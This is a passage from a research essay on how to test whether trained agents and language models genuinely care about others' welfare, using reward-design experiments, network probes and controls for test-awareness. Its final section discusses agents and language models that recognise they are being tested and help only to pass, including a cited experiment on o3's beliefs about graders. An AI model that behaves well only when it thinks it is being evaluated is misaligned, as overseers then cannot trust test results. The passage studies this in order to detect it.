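For the last column, the recipient's needs must conflict with the proxy. Mohamed's test made apples worth twice as much to some agents, but every agent still benefited from receiving them. A stronger test would introduce a neighbour that gets ill from apples and visibly avoids them. An agent serving the proxy would keep offering apples, while one that tracks the neighbour's condition would stop and look for something else to offer. Before the test, the agent needs enough experience of neighbours with different needs to interpret the signs, or a caring agent could fail out of ignorance.

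### The missing training experiment

The decisive experiment would train three groups of agents from scratch, without human text. The groups would have the same networks, starting parameters, games and pool of partners, differing only in reward. Agents in the first group would receive their own points, agents in the second would receive the group's average, and agents in the third would receive their own points plus half the average of the others' points. Neighbours would need different things at different times, and most would repay help, so that even the individually rewarded agents would learn to give it. Because shared reward is noisier, the experimenter should compare the groups when they are equally skilled rather than after equal amounts of training.

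Every agent would also learn a useless habit for comparison, such as pulling a lever that earns it as much training reward as helping does. The experimenter would then stop rewarding lever pulls, introduce neighbours that can't return help, and reward every agent individually. Pulling the lever and helping these neighbours would now lower an agent's reward by the same amount. The experimenter would freeze some copies of each agent and keep training others, to see how fast the two behaviours faded.

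If help faded as quickly as lever-pulling in all three groups, habit would explain why it had persisted. The third view would gain support if only the groups with shared and mixed rewards helped powerless neighbours, and gave up more to do so when the benefit was larger. If their help also outlasted the lever habit, that would favour the fifth view. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be individually rewarded agents passing the same tests. Testing the fourth view would require an additional group whose reward functions evolve.

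Part of this experiment has already been done. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes two simulated chefs on opposite sides of a counter, controlled by one network. Only one chef could reach the ingredients, which the other needed to make soup. The chefs split the reward for each delivered soup equally, but training also gave them credit for useful steps. When they shared the credit for placing ingredients, they made 13.8 useful placements per episode and earned about 68 points. When the chef who placed an ingredient got all the credit, they made 2.1 useful placements and earned 0.4 points, although the team's total credit for each step was the same.

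The result shows that who receives the credit can determine whether an agent learns to help. But the researchers trained new chefs for each arrangement, so they did not test whether an experienced supplier would keep supplying after losing its share of the credit. Willis and colleagues changed the reward of already trained agents, but from individual towards shared reward, and this test requires the opposite change.

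### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for concern in the network's internal activity. A common method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from that activity, such as how hungry a neighbour is. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the network carries information about the neighbour's hunger. This would be evidence that the agent's behaviour is not just a habit triggered by, say, the neighbour's colour.

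Evidence that an agent tracks another's welfare would not show that it cares, because an exploiter needs the same information. An agent that sells food at the highest price its neighbour will pay has to know how hungry the neighbour is. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out how someone is doing) from motivational empathy (the drive to help), and Mohamed and colleagues built their agents with a separate part for each. The same estimate of how well a neighbour is doing could lead an agent to help the neighbour or, if the agent is averse to inequality, to attack it.

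A better test is to change the internal signal and observe the agent's behaviour. Suppose researchers raise the network's estimate of its neighbour's hunger while the neighbour's actual hunger stays the same. A caring agent should give more food, and an exploiter should charge more for it. The researchers would also have to hold the agent's expected gain constant, since an agent that expects a favour in return might also give more to a hungrier neighbour. In agents trained on shared reward, the expected gain includes the neighbour's reward, so holding it constant could suppress real concern as well as self-interest. The test would therefore work better after the switch to individual reward, once the agent has learned to predict its own reward separately.

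Cassel and colleagues say interpretability, introspection and counterfactual experiments might identify genuine regard for welfare in language models, but they applied none of these methods. Their findings suggest first changing a model's internal estimate of a recipient's need and measuring how its gifts change under each label. If the gifts changed equally under every label, the labels would probably be affecting something else, such as trust.

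### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects a test has another reason to help, because it can't be certain that its help will go unobserved. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is testing it, and that passing would be worth 10 points. Helping then has an expected return of 1 point, so the agent will sacrifice up to 1 point to help even a recipient that cannot respond. When the recipient gains 4 points, this agent would make the same choices as the agent with a welfare weight of 0.25.

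Small agents trained from scratch can behave differently when something looks unusual, even though they have no concept of a test. The winning entry in the Melting Pot contest included a function that distinguished its teammates from the strangers it met during evaluation. An agent could learn a similar distinction and be considerate to only one group. Experimenters can make this harder by placing strangers and powerless recipients in ordinary training episodes, without rewarding the agent for how it treats them, so that their presence no longer indicates a test.

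Language models can recognise a test from its content. The models that Cassel and colleagues studied mentioned that they might be in a test in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, but the researchers still expect that recognising this possibility may have influenced behaviour, since it need not appear in the transcript. They add that models sometimes mistake real use for a test, so a result can still be representative when a model treats the situation as a test.

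Experimenters can partly check whether an agent is helping only to pass the test by varying how much the recipient gains. Such an agent has no reason to give up more when the recipient gains more, unless it thinks the examiner is looking for that. Experimenters could also adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They would train some copies of a model to believe that graders reward generosity and others to believe that graders reward keeping resources, then give both the same powerless recipient. The difference in how much the two groups helped would show how much of the help depended on beliefs about the grader. Help that remained when the model believed graders would penalise helping would be harder to explain as an attempt to pass, though it could still come from habit.
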